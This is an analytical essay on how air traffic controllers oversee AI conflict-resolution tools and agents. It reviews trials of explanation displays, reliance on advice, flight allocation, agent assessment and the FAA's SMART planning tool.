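Another display circles the aircraft that constrain the choice, here DJK0905 and ABC123. The circles show why the software did not turn IVB995 left, but not whether a 15-degree turn is enough.

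A preview shows where each aircraft will be at successive moments, and it can also show what happens if the controller waits. After a wait of a minute and a half, each aircraft is 28 NM from the crossing point, and the same turn leaves only 5.2 NM between them.

A text reason might read "Right 15, passes 7 NM behind DJK0905, left blocked by ABC123".

The last option is to show the algorithm's search, either by drawing the routes it tried or by charting which inputs influenced it most. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) charts the inputs for an agent that steers one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. The agent estimates the value of turning left, turning right or going straight. Each bar shows how much the highest of these estimates would change if one input, such as the aircraft's heading, changed slightly.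 Near the zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates are the tallest, but a controller can't tell from them whether the turn will clear the zone. The bars are also hard to interpret because the zone never moves in this simulation, so the agent never had to learn what to do if it did. Mehmeti and colleagues did not test the chart on controllers.

If the software placed DJK0905 at a point 5 NM too far along its route, it would propose turning IVB995 only 5 degrees and predict a miss distance of 5.8 NM, when the true distance would be 2.5 NM.

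| Display | What the controller would see if DJK0905 were misplaced |
|---|---|
| Proposed heading and miss distance | A safe-looking 5.8 NM, which she could find to be wrong by measuring on the radar |
| Range of safe headings and speeds | A no-go area that points about 4 degrees away from DJK0905's position on the radar |
| Constraining aircraft | The same two aircraft circled as before |
| Preview | DJK0905 starting 5 NM from its radar position |
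| Text reason | The wrong distance, in words |
| Algorithm's search | A thorough search around the wrong position |

A controller can find the error only by comparing the display with the radar, which is easiest when the display gives a distance or a position.

### Controllers who preferred outcomes

Three European research projects tried such displays on controllers around 2022. One, TAPAS, ran a three-day simulation of two high-altitude sectors at the Madrid centre. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe software that searched for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and listed each one in a table with the aircraft and their altitudes, the time left, the closest distance and a severity score. Another list ranked the clearances that might solve the conflict. The software did not explain how its algorithm had chosen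 them.

The Spanish controllers thought this was enough. They mainly wanted to see which flights were involved, how long they had, how close the aircraft would come, what the best solution was, and when an aircraft could return to its planned route. They preferred to see a single solution, with others available on request. A graphical view of the conflict added little to what the radar already showed. But when the researchers moved the software's display from a second screen onto the radar screen, the controllers no longer had to look away from the traffic, which they found very useful.

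Controllers also tended to accept clearances they would not have chosen themselves, as long as the clearances solved the conflict. Valle and colleagues concluded that seeing the effect of a solution before deciding seemed more valuable than an explanation.

TAPAS also tested a tool for traffic managers, who plan a day ahead and have more time. The tool used decision trees to explain the delay it gave each flight. Even these managers did not want to see the algorithm's step-by-step workings during operations, though they thought this detail would probably be useful in training and certification. They already work with a EUROCONTROL algorithm that assigns delays without explaining them, and they trust it because it solves the problem.

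In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues report on ARTIMATION, a project that directly compared three displays. Its software started with many candidate solutions, each a set of routes for all the aircraft involved. It scored them on how long any conflicts lasted, how long the routes were and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It then repeatedly altered and combined candidates, mostly the best-scoring ones.

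The "black box" display showed only the algorithm's chosen solution, with the instructions in order and the minimum distance between the aircraft. The heat map added the routes the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. The storyboard presented the solution as a series of steps, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and showed what to do if the controller did not act immediately.

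The trial's 21 participants were either experts (mostly instructors and former controllers) or students about to leave training. The paper's abstract gives ten experts and eleven students, but its method section gives eleven experts and ten students, which fits the results better. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, drew the solution they would use and answered questions.

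All eleven experts and six of the ten students preferred the black box. Of the other students, three preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard. The experts said the black box was easier to understand and let them decide faster. Participants also worried that the heat map could hide important information on the radar.

The extra explanation did not even make people feel that they understood the software better. When experts rated their understanding of how it had generated its advice, the averages were 4.0 out of 5 for the black box, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard. Students gave 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. In a breakdown by difficulty, understanding of why the software had proposed a solution fell from about 4.3 for easy conflicts to 3.4 for hard ones, whichever display people used. (The averages in this breakdown fit nine respondents and could not come from 21. They may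 belong to an earlier round with nine controllers, which Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, describe.)

The name "black box" is misleading, because this display included the minimum distance, which a controller can check. The experts rejected the details of the search, but the trial did not test whether they would have been satisfied with a display that left out the distance.

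Participants had up to a minute to study one conflict, with no other traffic to handle, yet many said the detailed displays took too long. Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out of tasks done under time pressure and using them in training and later review.

### Advice that shows its target distance

The third project, MAHALO, tested whether personalised or transparent advice would be more useful. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report that 34 controllers took part and that they analysed data from 32, of whom 18 were in Italy and 14 in Sweden. (A later paper on the project's design guidelines gives the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another.)

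Each controller first solved 36 short conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they returned to supervise software that detected conflicts and proposed headings. Some of the advice matched the controller's own habits, some matched the group's, and some came from a model designed to find the best solution regardless of either. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns in how that controller had solved repeated conflicts.

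They also varied the display. The simplest version showed only the proposed heading. The second added the Solution Space Diagram, and the third showed both plus text giving the software's target distance. With two conflicts, three kinds of advice and three displays, each controller did 18 runs.

The display had no significant overall effect on any measure. The kind of advice did, but inconsistently. Controllers agreed with the optimised advice more than with their personal advice on one conflict in Italy, but less on one in Sweden. The optimised advice was very different in the two countries, coming early and aiming for about 7 NM in Italy but coming late and aiming for more than 10 NM in Sweden.

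Westin and colleagues then split the controllers by how close their usual separation distance was to the target of the optimised advice. With more information, the closer group's opinion of the advice tended to stay the same or improve, while the other group liked the advice less and changed it more. For example, when the text gave the target on one of the Italian conflicts, the median change to that target was 0 NM in the closer group and 2.57 NM in the other.

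The groups had only seven or nine people each. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts allowed 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, but the measures overlap and one of the eleven was in the opposite direction. The pattern is still plausible, because a controller who likes a margin of 7 NM can't easily tell from a heading alone that the software is aiming for 10 NM, but can when the display shows the number.

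The text probably helped the second group judge whether the advice suited them, even though it did not lead them to accept it. Westin and colleagues similarly argue that transparency should help controllers make an informed decision, which may mean that they accept less advice.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, draw design guidelines from the same project. They suggest that showing the distance the advice aims for would be enough when time is short, and that controllers should otherwise choose what they see and when. They also conclude that controllers don't need transparency while the system is doing the right thing. That conclusion is of little use to a controller at the console, because the controller is trying to find out whether the system is doing the right thing.

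Another of their guidelines is that software should give its advice before the controller has decided what to do. This might well lead her to accept the advice more often, but it would also weaken one of her best checks on it. If she has already decided to turn IVB995 about 15 degrees, advice to turn it 5 degrees will look odd. If she sees the advice first, she may never work out a turn of her own to compare it with.

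### When controllers want reasons

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier projects for assuming that controllers need explanations and then testing how to display them. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which AI proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another, then considered eleven reasons for wanting an explanation.

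All eight controllers wanted an explanation for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted to know why the AI had treated two similar conflicts differently, and six wanted to learn from it, though two said such explanations mattered more after the shift. Only half wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the advice. One said they would mostly not need an explanation after rejecting the advice, while another thought an explanation could completely change a decision.

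Controllers also ranked the eleven goals by importance. Safety came first, and reports and conversations with supervisors came last. The differences between the rankings were not statistically significant, which isn't surprising with eight people. But controllers seemed to most want explanations for the tasks they ranked as least important, probably because they do those tasks when they have time to read.

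Some of these explanations would not help anyone check the software. Two controllers liked the idea that AI could write a report that protected them. An explanation written to defend a decision may leave out the facts that count against it.

When the advice matched their own view, seven of the eight did not need an explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on request. Skipping the explanation saves time, but a controller who misses the same things as the software, or who relies on it too much, will see no reason to ask for one.

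Doubt did not necessarily make controllers want explanations either. Five said they would not need one if they distrusted a new system, and one reasoned that they would be sceptical of all its output. There is some sense in this, because a faulty system can produce a fluent explanation of faulty advice, and a controller may be better off looking at the traffic.

For live work, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button that brings up a few words or highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar. For use after the shift, they wanted fuller explanations alongside a replay of the traffic. None of them had used the system, so their opinions are weak evidence of which explanation would lead to better decisions.

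### Controllers watching Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird held sessions in which controllers watched its two agents handle simulated traffic. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) chose what to display after talking to controllers, as they describe in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. When the observer selects a flight, the display circles the other aircraft that limit what that flight can safely and efficiently do. It also lists each agent's recent clearances and, for the agent called Falcon, draws the planned routes.

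Hawk's circles mark any aircraft that could lose separation with the selected one. Falcon finds the aircraft that affect a new arrival, then the aircraft that affect those, and plans for all of them together. Falcon can therefore circle a flight because it affects a second flight, even if it would never come near the selected one.

The controllers thought aloud as they watched and found mistakes. Hawk had marked a flight called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft was catching up with it. The difference in speed was 12 knots, so the gap was closing by only 1 NM every five minutes, and the controllers decided that TomJet was "never really relevant traffic". The circle showed them which traffic Hawk was treating as relevant, so they could tell that it was being overcautious. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk was still steering a flight that could have gone back to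 its own navigation.

Falcon's complete plans gave controllers more information, but one controller called it "a lot to interpret". Hawk, which selects only the next clearance, was generally easier to follow.

Understanding the agents did not always make the controllers trust them. The controllers often judged that the agents did not control traffic well, and one described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. If their criticisms were right, they were right to lose trust, and a display that preserved their trust would have been worse.

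The findings are preliminary, and the paper does not give the number of controllers. The controllers were asked to comment on the agents and had no traffic of their own to manage, so they were probably more alert to mistakes than they would be at work. The researchers also did not count the errors that controllers missed. Circles could even make some errors harder to find, because people may look only at the circled aircraft, much as Bowden and colleagues' participants over-relied on highlighting.

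### Catching wrong advice and accepting advice

Many trials measure how often people accept advice. Suppose 90 of 100 advisories are right and 10 are wrong. With one display, controllers accept 88 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. With another, they accept 84 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. Acceptance is 97% with the first display and 87% with the second, so the first appears better by this measure. A trial in which all the advice was right would also favour the first display.

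Correct reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The first display leads to 9 acceptances of wrong advice and 2 rejections of right advice, and the second leads to 3 and 6. If accepting wrong advice loses nine points and rejecting right advice loses one, as in Strickland and colleagues' experiment, the total loss is 83 points with the first display and 33 with the second.

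Acceptance also depends on what the software lets controllers do. In MAHALO, the Swedish controllers could reject the advice, but those in Italy had no button for rejecting it and could only execute it as given or with changes.

One experiment included mistakes in the software's advice to test whether a display helped people catch them. Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology supervised simulated traffic using the Solution Space Diagram. They knew the diagram well, but none was a professional controller. For half of them, clicking on a no-go area highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its no-go area. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice before the software carried it out.

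In some runs, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 NM behind where the radar showed it. The diagram and the advice used the reported position, so three of the four pieces of advice in the run were wrong. Participants could find the fault by comparing the diagram with the radar, and the highlighting made this easier.

In complex traffic, participants with the highlighting were significantly more likely to work out which aircraft was at fault and how. But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and both groups often accepted it. Many participants accepted advice to get manual control of the aircraft, and then changed its course. Others noticed an error but thought the advice was safe but inefficient, so they accepted and adjusted it, which did not solve the real problem.

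With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on rejections. It does show that accepting advice, believing it and understanding what is wrong with it are different things, and that a count of clicks on "accept" does not distinguish between them.

More information about the traffic can also help when an aid fails, even if it doesn't explain the aid. In *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021) combined an aid that proposed solutions to conflicts with a display of the aircraft's vertical paths. The aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and reduced workload by 46.4% compared with working by hand. When it failed for the first time, the awareness controllers gained from the vertical display offset the loss of performance by 30%. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) reported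 that the two tools together helped both novices and professionals, even when the aid was imperfect.

Trapsilawati and Chen describe a display like this in *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and SA*. It shows when an aircraft will reach each waypoint and at what level, so a controller could use it to see that IVB995 will still be close to DJK0905's level when their paths cross. Their simulation took the vertical paths from the script that controlled the traffic, so the paths were presumably accurate. In real traffic, the display would not be an independent check on the aid if both took their climb rates from the same source.

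| Trial | Did it include wrong advice or faults? | What it found about catching them |
|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | None planted | No direct evidence |
| ARTIMATION | None planted | No direct evidence |
| TAPAS | Malfunctions in some highly automated runs | Controllers noticed in all of these runs and took over, but the trial had no comparison display |
| Delft experiment | Three of four pieces of advice in runs with a fault | Highlighting helped diagnosis in complex traffic, with no significant gain in rejections |
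| Trapsilawati and colleagues | The aid failed in some cases | A vertical display partly offset the first failure |
| Hawk and Falcon sessions | The agents' own mistakes | Controllers diagnosed some, but nobody counted the ones they missed |

Valle and colleagues say the detections in TAPAS were what they would expect from well-trained controllers. The participants pointed out that controllers who had spent years only monitoring might do worse.

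There is some evidence that displays help people notice failures when they show the traffic more clearly or make it easier to compare the software's output with the radar. None of these trials shows that explaining the algorithm itself has the same benefit. There is also little evidence that explanations simply make controllers more accepting, since they mostly didn't in ARTIMATION and MAHALO.

### What to show, and when

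A controller who wants to check a tool may still refuse a detailed explanation, and she can be right to do so. In the earlier rule, p is the chance that the tool is wrong, q is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss if it gets through and c is the cost of checking. The net benefit of a check is then

p × q × L − c

In this hypothetical example, L is again 10,000. A glance at the predicted distance and the radar catches 60% of errors and carries a penalty of 5, while a detailed explanation catches 90% and carries a penalty of 20.

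| Case | Benefit of a glance | Benefit of the detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic (p = 0.001) | 1 | −11 |
| Known weak spot (p = 0.016) | 91 | 124 |

In ordinary traffic, only an explanation that the controller can read at a glance is worthwhile. In situations the tool handles poorly, a detailed explanation is better, provided it helps her catch more errors. An explanation based on the same wrong data as the advice might help her catch almost none, however long she studies it.

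#### During live control

The display should therefore first show outcomes the controller can check. For IVB995, these are the new heading, the predicted miss distance, the time left and the aircraft it has to avoid. These should always be visible, because controllers who agree with the advice are unlikely to ask for more information. They should also appear on the radar screen, where she can compare them with the aircraft's positions without looking away.

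A "Why?" button could bring up the blocked headings or a short reason, and a further step could show the algorithm's search to anyone who wants it. Showing this detail only on request also avoids covering traffic, which was one of the complaints about the heat map.

#### During a failure

When a tool fails, a controller needs to know quickly which outputs to stop using and which aircraft they affect. The controllers in TAPAS wanted highly automated software to warn them when it malfunctioned. The cause matters if it changes what the controller should do, as it did for the Delft participants who mistook wrong advice for merely inefficient advice. Otherwise she can leave the cause to the engineers and deal with the traffic.

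However, software can warn only of faults it detects. If it has the wrong position for DJK0905 and no second source to check against, it will give its advice as usual, without a warning.

#### In training

Trainees have time to pause, so the heat maps and storyboards that slow down live work may be useful to them. ARTIMATION's participants thought so, although two warned that trainees who used AI too early might copy its strategies before developing their own.

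*Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment in which 16 students learned either with an interface designed to speed up their learning or through instruction. When all of them moved to a conventional radar display, the two groups' overall performance did not differ significantly. The students who had used the interface showed signs of more critical reflection, which delayed their actions but occasionally helped them solve unfamiliar conflicts. Thinking longer might help in training but cause problems in a busy sector.

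#### In later review

Reviewers need to reconstruct what the software did and what the controller could see at the time. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another experimental agent, with a timeline that links each conflict to the strategy the agent chose and the changes it made to its plan. Instructors and controllers can replay the timeline step by step and judge whether an expert would have made the same choices. A replay of IVB995's turn should also include the radar positions, because reviewers could otherwise follow all of the agent's reasoning and not notice that DJK0905 was in the wrong place.

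#### Known weak spots

Engineers and experienced controllers often know where a tool tends to fail, and the display could show this when it matters. For example, it could print the assumed rate of 1,500 feet per minute beside a predicted climb, which would remind the controller to ask the pilot about the climb rate. She would then know that a check was worthwhile and what to check.

None of the trials in the table tested such notes. The best support for them comes from the experiment by Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, in which participants were better at catching a missed conflict when they expected low reliability at that moment. A general caution beside every aircraft would probably not work as well, because controllers would soon learn to ignore it. The notes would also have to change whenever the software did.

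## How oversight is arranged around the controller

A note that a predicted climb may be wrong is useful only if the controller still has time to act and the authority to overrule the software. Her time and authority both depend on how she and the software divide the work.

### Four ways to share the work

| Arrangement | What the controller must notice | What she must decide | What she must do |
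|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags conflicts and she solves them | Conflicts the tool missed | Whether an alert is real, and how to solve the conflict | Give the instruction |
| The tool proposes solutions and she accepts them | Missed conflicts and flaws in the proposal | Whether to accept, change or reject it | Approve the instruction or give another |
| An agent controls and she intervenes | A bad or missing instruction anywhere in the sector | Whether to step in, and when | Take over from the agent |
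| She and the software each control some of the flights | Conflicts among her own flights, and between hers and the software's | Which flights to delegate or take back, if she has the choice | Control her own flights |

A very critical controller and a complacent one can both fail under each arrangement, but in different ways. When the tool only flags conflicts, the critical controller dismisses a real alert about IVB995 because the last ten alerts were false. The complacent controller approves the climb because she sees no alert, but she still gives every instruction herself, so she has to think about each flight now and then.

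When the tool proposes solutions, an overly critical controller rejects a sound turn and spends time working out her own while other aircraft wait. A complacent controller accepts a turn that keeps IVB995 clear of DJK0905 but sends it toward ABC123.

Much then depends on what happens if the controller does nothing. Some systems act only with her consent, and others act unless she vetoes the proposal. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong. She is too busy to look at one in five, and she catches 60% of the wrong ones she does look at. Under a veto rule, an average of 5.2 wrong proposals go ahead: 2 that she never saw and 3.2 that she looked at but failed to catch. Under a consent rule only the 3.2 go ahead, but 198 good proposals are also held up, and some of those would have solved conflicts. If she approves everything without looking, all 10 wrong proposals go ahead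 under either rule.

When an agent controls the sector, the critical controller keeps intervening. An agent like Falcon plans for several aircraft together, so each intervention may disrupt the rest of its plan, and she could end up with more work than if she had controlled the traffic alone. The complacent controller stops following the traffic, so when the agent makes a mistake, she has to work out what all the aircraft are doing before she can correct it.

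When the software controls some flights and the controller controls the others, a critical controller takes flights back until she has nearly all of them. A complacent controller ignores the software's flights, including those about to conflict with her own.

### Dividing the flights

A provider can automate a little more of the work on every flight, or automate some flights almost completely and leave the rest to the controller. De Rooij's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), examines the second approach. He links the first to well-known problems, such as losing track of the traffic, sudden peaks in workload and fading skills. Under the second, either the controller or the software is responsible for each flight, and the controller always has some aircraft to handle herself.

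Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre is already developing such a system. The centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. It plans to let software fully control simple, routine flights while controllers keep the complex ones. De Rooij worked with professional controllers from Maastricht to find out how to choose which flights the software should control.

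In his first simulation, controllers chose which flights to delegate to the software. It suggested some, but they mostly ignored its suggestions. Most also rejected the idea of giving the software one sector and the controller another, preferring to divide flights by how the flights interact.

Interactions matter because of what happens when the software has IVB995 and the controller has DJK0905. If the two come into conflict, each side may wait for the other to act, or both may act and create a new problem. If a provider gave the software a share *a* of the flights at random, the expected share of conflicts that were mixed in this way would be

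2a(1 − a)

If software handled 30% of flights, 42% of conflicts would be between one of its flights and one of the controller's. Giving the software only flights that are unlikely to conflict with the controller's should make that share much lower.

Such a scheme needs a way to judge how complex a single flight is. De Rooij added one flight at a time to snapshots of real traffic and asked controllers to rate its complexity. Their ratings differed, but they reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights. The ratings seemed to depend mostly on where and when the flight might interact with others. This suggests one scheme could suit most controllers, at least if it automates only the clearly simple flights.

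De Rooij's last and most realistic simulation compared division by interaction with a simpler division by traffic flow. Controllers preferred division by interaction, which was also slightly more efficient. He concluded that the software should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and should have the same agreements with neighbouring sectors built in, because this reduces mixed conflicts.

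Preference and efficiency do not measure oversight, though. If the software mishandled a routine flight, the controller would have to notice a problem with an aircraft that the arrangement had encouraged her to ignore. Practice on complex flights should help her keep her skills, but she would have no easy flights to give her a rest. If the software failed, she would suddenly have to handle all the traffic, which is what the Swedish controllers feared when they imagined becoming a backup.

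### Delegating only the minor tasks

CODA, a European project, takes a more cautious approach in which the controller always keeps the job of separating aircraft to prevent collisions. The assistant can take over only non-critical tasks that help to keep traffic orderly. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design.

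The assistant has three modes. In the first, manual mode, it monitors the situation and informs the controller. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for her to confirm it. In the third, it starts the action, notifies her and lets her veto it. It chooses the mode based on the traffic, the tasks waiting and the controller's readiness, using current conditions and a short forecast. Sensors that record brain activity, heart activity, eye movements and skin conductance could help it estimate whether she is tired or overloaded.

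The forecast lets the assistant change modes before a busy period, so the controller does not have to handle the change during one. But adaptive delegation still gives her the most help when she is busy, which is also when the students in Griffiths and colleagues' study were worse at catching the automation's misses.

Limiting the assistant to non-critical tasks reduces the possible harm, but it may be hard to decide which tasks are non-critical. For example, if the assistant agreed IVB995's exit level with the next sector, a mistake could send the aircraft into that sector at the same level as another.

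Veyrié and colleagues used workshops with expert controllers to set limits on what the assistant may do, when it may change modes, how far ahead it should show its plans and how much it should explain. The paper describes a design and does not measure performance, so it is evidence of the terms on which controllers might accept delegation, but not of whether they would catch the assistant's mistakes.

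### Testing an agent like a trainee

Anyone who supervises an agent needs to know what it does badly, so Project Bluebird gives its agents the practical tests from the five-month basic course at NATS. In the procedure Carvell and colleagues describe, an agent controls traffic in three half-hour simulations that the researchers withheld from its training. An instructor grades four competencies on a four-point scale and writes a report on each run. A separate assessor reads the reports and rates each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The test does not cover radio technique because the agents send their instructions straight to the simulator.

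| Agent and date of test | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved after its developers acted on the first reports. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft did not reach their agreed exit levels and found that Hawk's plans "did not always feel fully developed". In August, every aircraft reached its level, and Hawk was moving aircraft early to make room for climbs and descents. But both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so Hawk might improve less on new ones.

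Both agents were unsatisfactory on safety, even though neither lost separation. The assessor counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk. The course requires each clearance to be safe on its own, whatever the weather does and however slowly the pilot responds. An agent that cleared IVB995 straight to FL 380, trusting it to climb past DJK0905 in time, would break this rule even if the aircraft climbed fast enough that nothing looked wrong on the radar.

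The rule also makes an agent easier for a human to supervise, because the agent controls in safe stages. If IVB995 climbs slowly towards FL 380, the supervisor may have only two minutes to notice and act, but if the agent has stopped it at FL 340, there is no emergency for her to notice. A record without any loss of separation does not show that an agent works this way.

Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree with one another. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59. This is far above chance, but a single instructor's grade is a rough measure, because one instructor's ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in another's. The instructors agreed as closely about agents as about trainees. Passing this test would qualify an agent only for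 the next stage of training, not for a working sector.

### Safeguards and what they cost

#### Time and means to intervene

Suppose a controller supervising an agent looks at each flight once every 90 seconds. She sees a mistake 45 seconds after it happens on average, and 90 seconds after at worst. EUROCONTROL suggests allowing another 50 to 70 seconds for the controller and pilot to react. The aircraft therefore starts to turn 95 to 115 seconds after the mistake on average, and up to 160 seconds after it at worst. If the aircraft must start to turn within two minutes of the mistake, she will sometimes be too late even if she scans steadily.

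The controller also needs a simple way to stop the software. CODA's designers require its help to be interruptible and reversible, so that she can return to manual work safely. This requirement is sensible, but it is based on reasoning and earlier research on automation, and the paper does not test it.

Reading the agent's announcements takes up some of the controller's attention. If an agent announces 60 actions an hour and each takes five seconds to read, she spends five minutes of the hour reading. The agent also has to act earlier or leave wider margins, so IVB995 may stay at FL 340 longer than it needs to.

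#### Practice by hand

UK controllers must spend 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their validation current, which permits them to work a particular sector. Procter and Rouncefield do not test whether 14 hours is enough, and the controllers they studied still do the work themselves. If hours spent watching an agent counted towards the total, a controller could meet the requirement without solving any conflicts. A provider that introduced agents would need to count hours of hands-on control, or perhaps the number of conflicts each controller solved.

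Practice on live traffic takes no extra working time, but the agent saves the controller little effort during those hours. For someone who works 140 hours a month, 14 hours is a tenth of the total, and some providers may find even that hard to spare. In March 2025, Nick Daniels, president of the American controllers' union, NATCA, told Congress that the country was 3,600 controllers short (NATCA, 2025).

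#### Training on known failures

Procter and Rouncefield recommend training in an agent's limits. This training should probably focus on specific failures, such as an aircraft climbing slowly when the software predicted a fast climb, though the evidence for this is indirect. In a study by Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, expecting low reliability at the right time helped participants catch a conflict that the automation missed. General instructions have a poor record of reducing automation bias.

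Assessment reports like those on Hawk could supply the examples. The training would take simulator time, and the provider would have to repeat part of it after each major software update. Controllers would make extra checks for a few kinds of traffic, but they might need fewer checks elsewhere.

#### Recording overrides and using them

If controllers keep rejecting the turns that software proposes for one type of aircraft, the software may have the wrong climb rate for it. A log of overrides would help engineers find such patterns and correct the advice or adjust the alert settings. Hawk's progress between January and August suggests that detailed feedback can work, but that feedback came from assessors who watched whole runs and explained their criticisms, while an override in live traffic comes with no explanation.

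Engineers could also misread the log. If controllers dismiss 1,000 alerts about aircraft that are levelling off, and 10 of those dismissals are mistakes, an engineer who treats every dismissed alert as false would suppress all 1,000, including the 10 valid ones. Comparing the dismissals with radar tracks would reveal some of the mistakes, but not those where a later instruction happened to keep the aircraft apart.

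A low override rate is also hard to interpret. A controller who rejects 2 proposals in 100 may have caught every error by software that is wrong 2% of the time, or only a fifth of the errors by software that is wrong 10% of the time. Simulator sessions with planted errors would distinguish the two cases.

Automatic logging adds nothing to the controller's workload, but asking her why she dismissed an alert does add to it. At three seconds each, explaining 100 dismissals would take five minutes of a shift, mostly when she is busy. Asking about a small sample after the shift would burden her less, though by then she may not remember her reasons.

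### Guidance and the controllers' unions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives guidance on oversight of AI in a concept paper, and published the second issue in 2024. As Veyrié and colleagues summarise it, level 2 covers systems in which people and AI work together under human oversight. (The agency's levels are separate from the National Research Council's ten.) Level 2B covers AI that can change its strategy and reallocate tasks in real time while maintaining a shared picture of the situation with the human. Veyrié and colleagues describe CODA as an early exploration rather than a mature level 2B system.

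The agency wants developers to document who does which task, preserve human oversight and give users timely information that they can understand. Its term "operational explainability" concerns the person using the system during the work. The guidance would apply well to a system that divides flights, because a controller needs to know at every moment which flights she is responsible for. But a supervisor could still stop monitoring the system even if the developer had documented the division perfectly.

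Procter and Rouncefield cite two works from 2025 for the warning that controllers could lose skills if they only supervise. One is Barry Kirwan's human-factors requirements for teams of people and AI in aviation, and the other is guidance by Philip Smith and colleagues on bringing AI into the FAA's systems. The warning applies most strongly when an agent controls the whole sector, and less to conflict alerts, because the controller still solves the conflicts herself.

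In March 2025, Daniels also stressed that NATCA, the American controllers' union, should be included in any initiative on staffing or modernisation. Its inclusion would let working controllers influence how the FAA divides work between people and software, but Daniels's statement does not show which arrangements the union would accept.

### A planning tool across the United States

The FAA began using its SMART tool around Washington on 21 September 2026, and on 10 November announced the tool's expansion to all 22 American en-route centres. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, to predict where there will be too many flights, and it recommends changes to schedules and routes.

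SMART makes recommendations but does not put them into effect. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*, describes three stages of human review. Specialists in Washington examine the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers, rather than the controllers talking to the aircraft, decide whether to act on them.

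Three stages may provide less protection than they seem to. If each independently caught half of the bad recommendations, only one in eight would get through, but nearly half might if everyone relied on the same forecast. A very critical local manager could reject a useful change and leave a sector congested. A complacent one could approve extra flights because the data showed enough controllers on duty, without checking who had come to work.

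The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a "planning layer". The tool does not separate aircraft, and the fact sheet confirms that controllers remain responsible for doing so. It also promises to identify "potential conflicts before they occur", but "conflicts" seems to include clashes between schedules, routes and capacity as well as aircraft that might come too close. Sean Duffy had earlier described a tool that would notify a controller up to two hours before a conflict, which sounds more like conflict detection. The November procedure has no step in which the software advises a controller directly.

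SMART can still make separation easier or harder. If it moves ten flights around a storm and into one sector, the controller there has ten more aircraft to keep apart. SMART should prevent such overloads when the forecast is good, but it could cause them if the forecast is wrong.

FAA officials say the tool is meant to help controllers, not replace them. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said that none of its facilities could see the whole national airspace "in a unified way". Sceptics in the same report wondered whether technology that helps airline dispatchers could work for all American air traffic. Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that other critics accept the tool might make the airspace more efficient but say it will not solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

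Politicians have asked mainly about testing. In early October, Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had been sceptical, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later, more than two dozen lawmakers called on the FAA to suspend the tool until the agency answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards the tool had to meet before it went nationwide. The November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

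The expansion came 50 days after the launch. If the 90-day evaluation began at launch, it would run until 20 December. By 10 November, the FAA said, the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is between three and four flights a day. These figures measure efficiency. To judge the oversight, the lawmakers would also need to know how many recommendations local managers rejected and whether they were right to.
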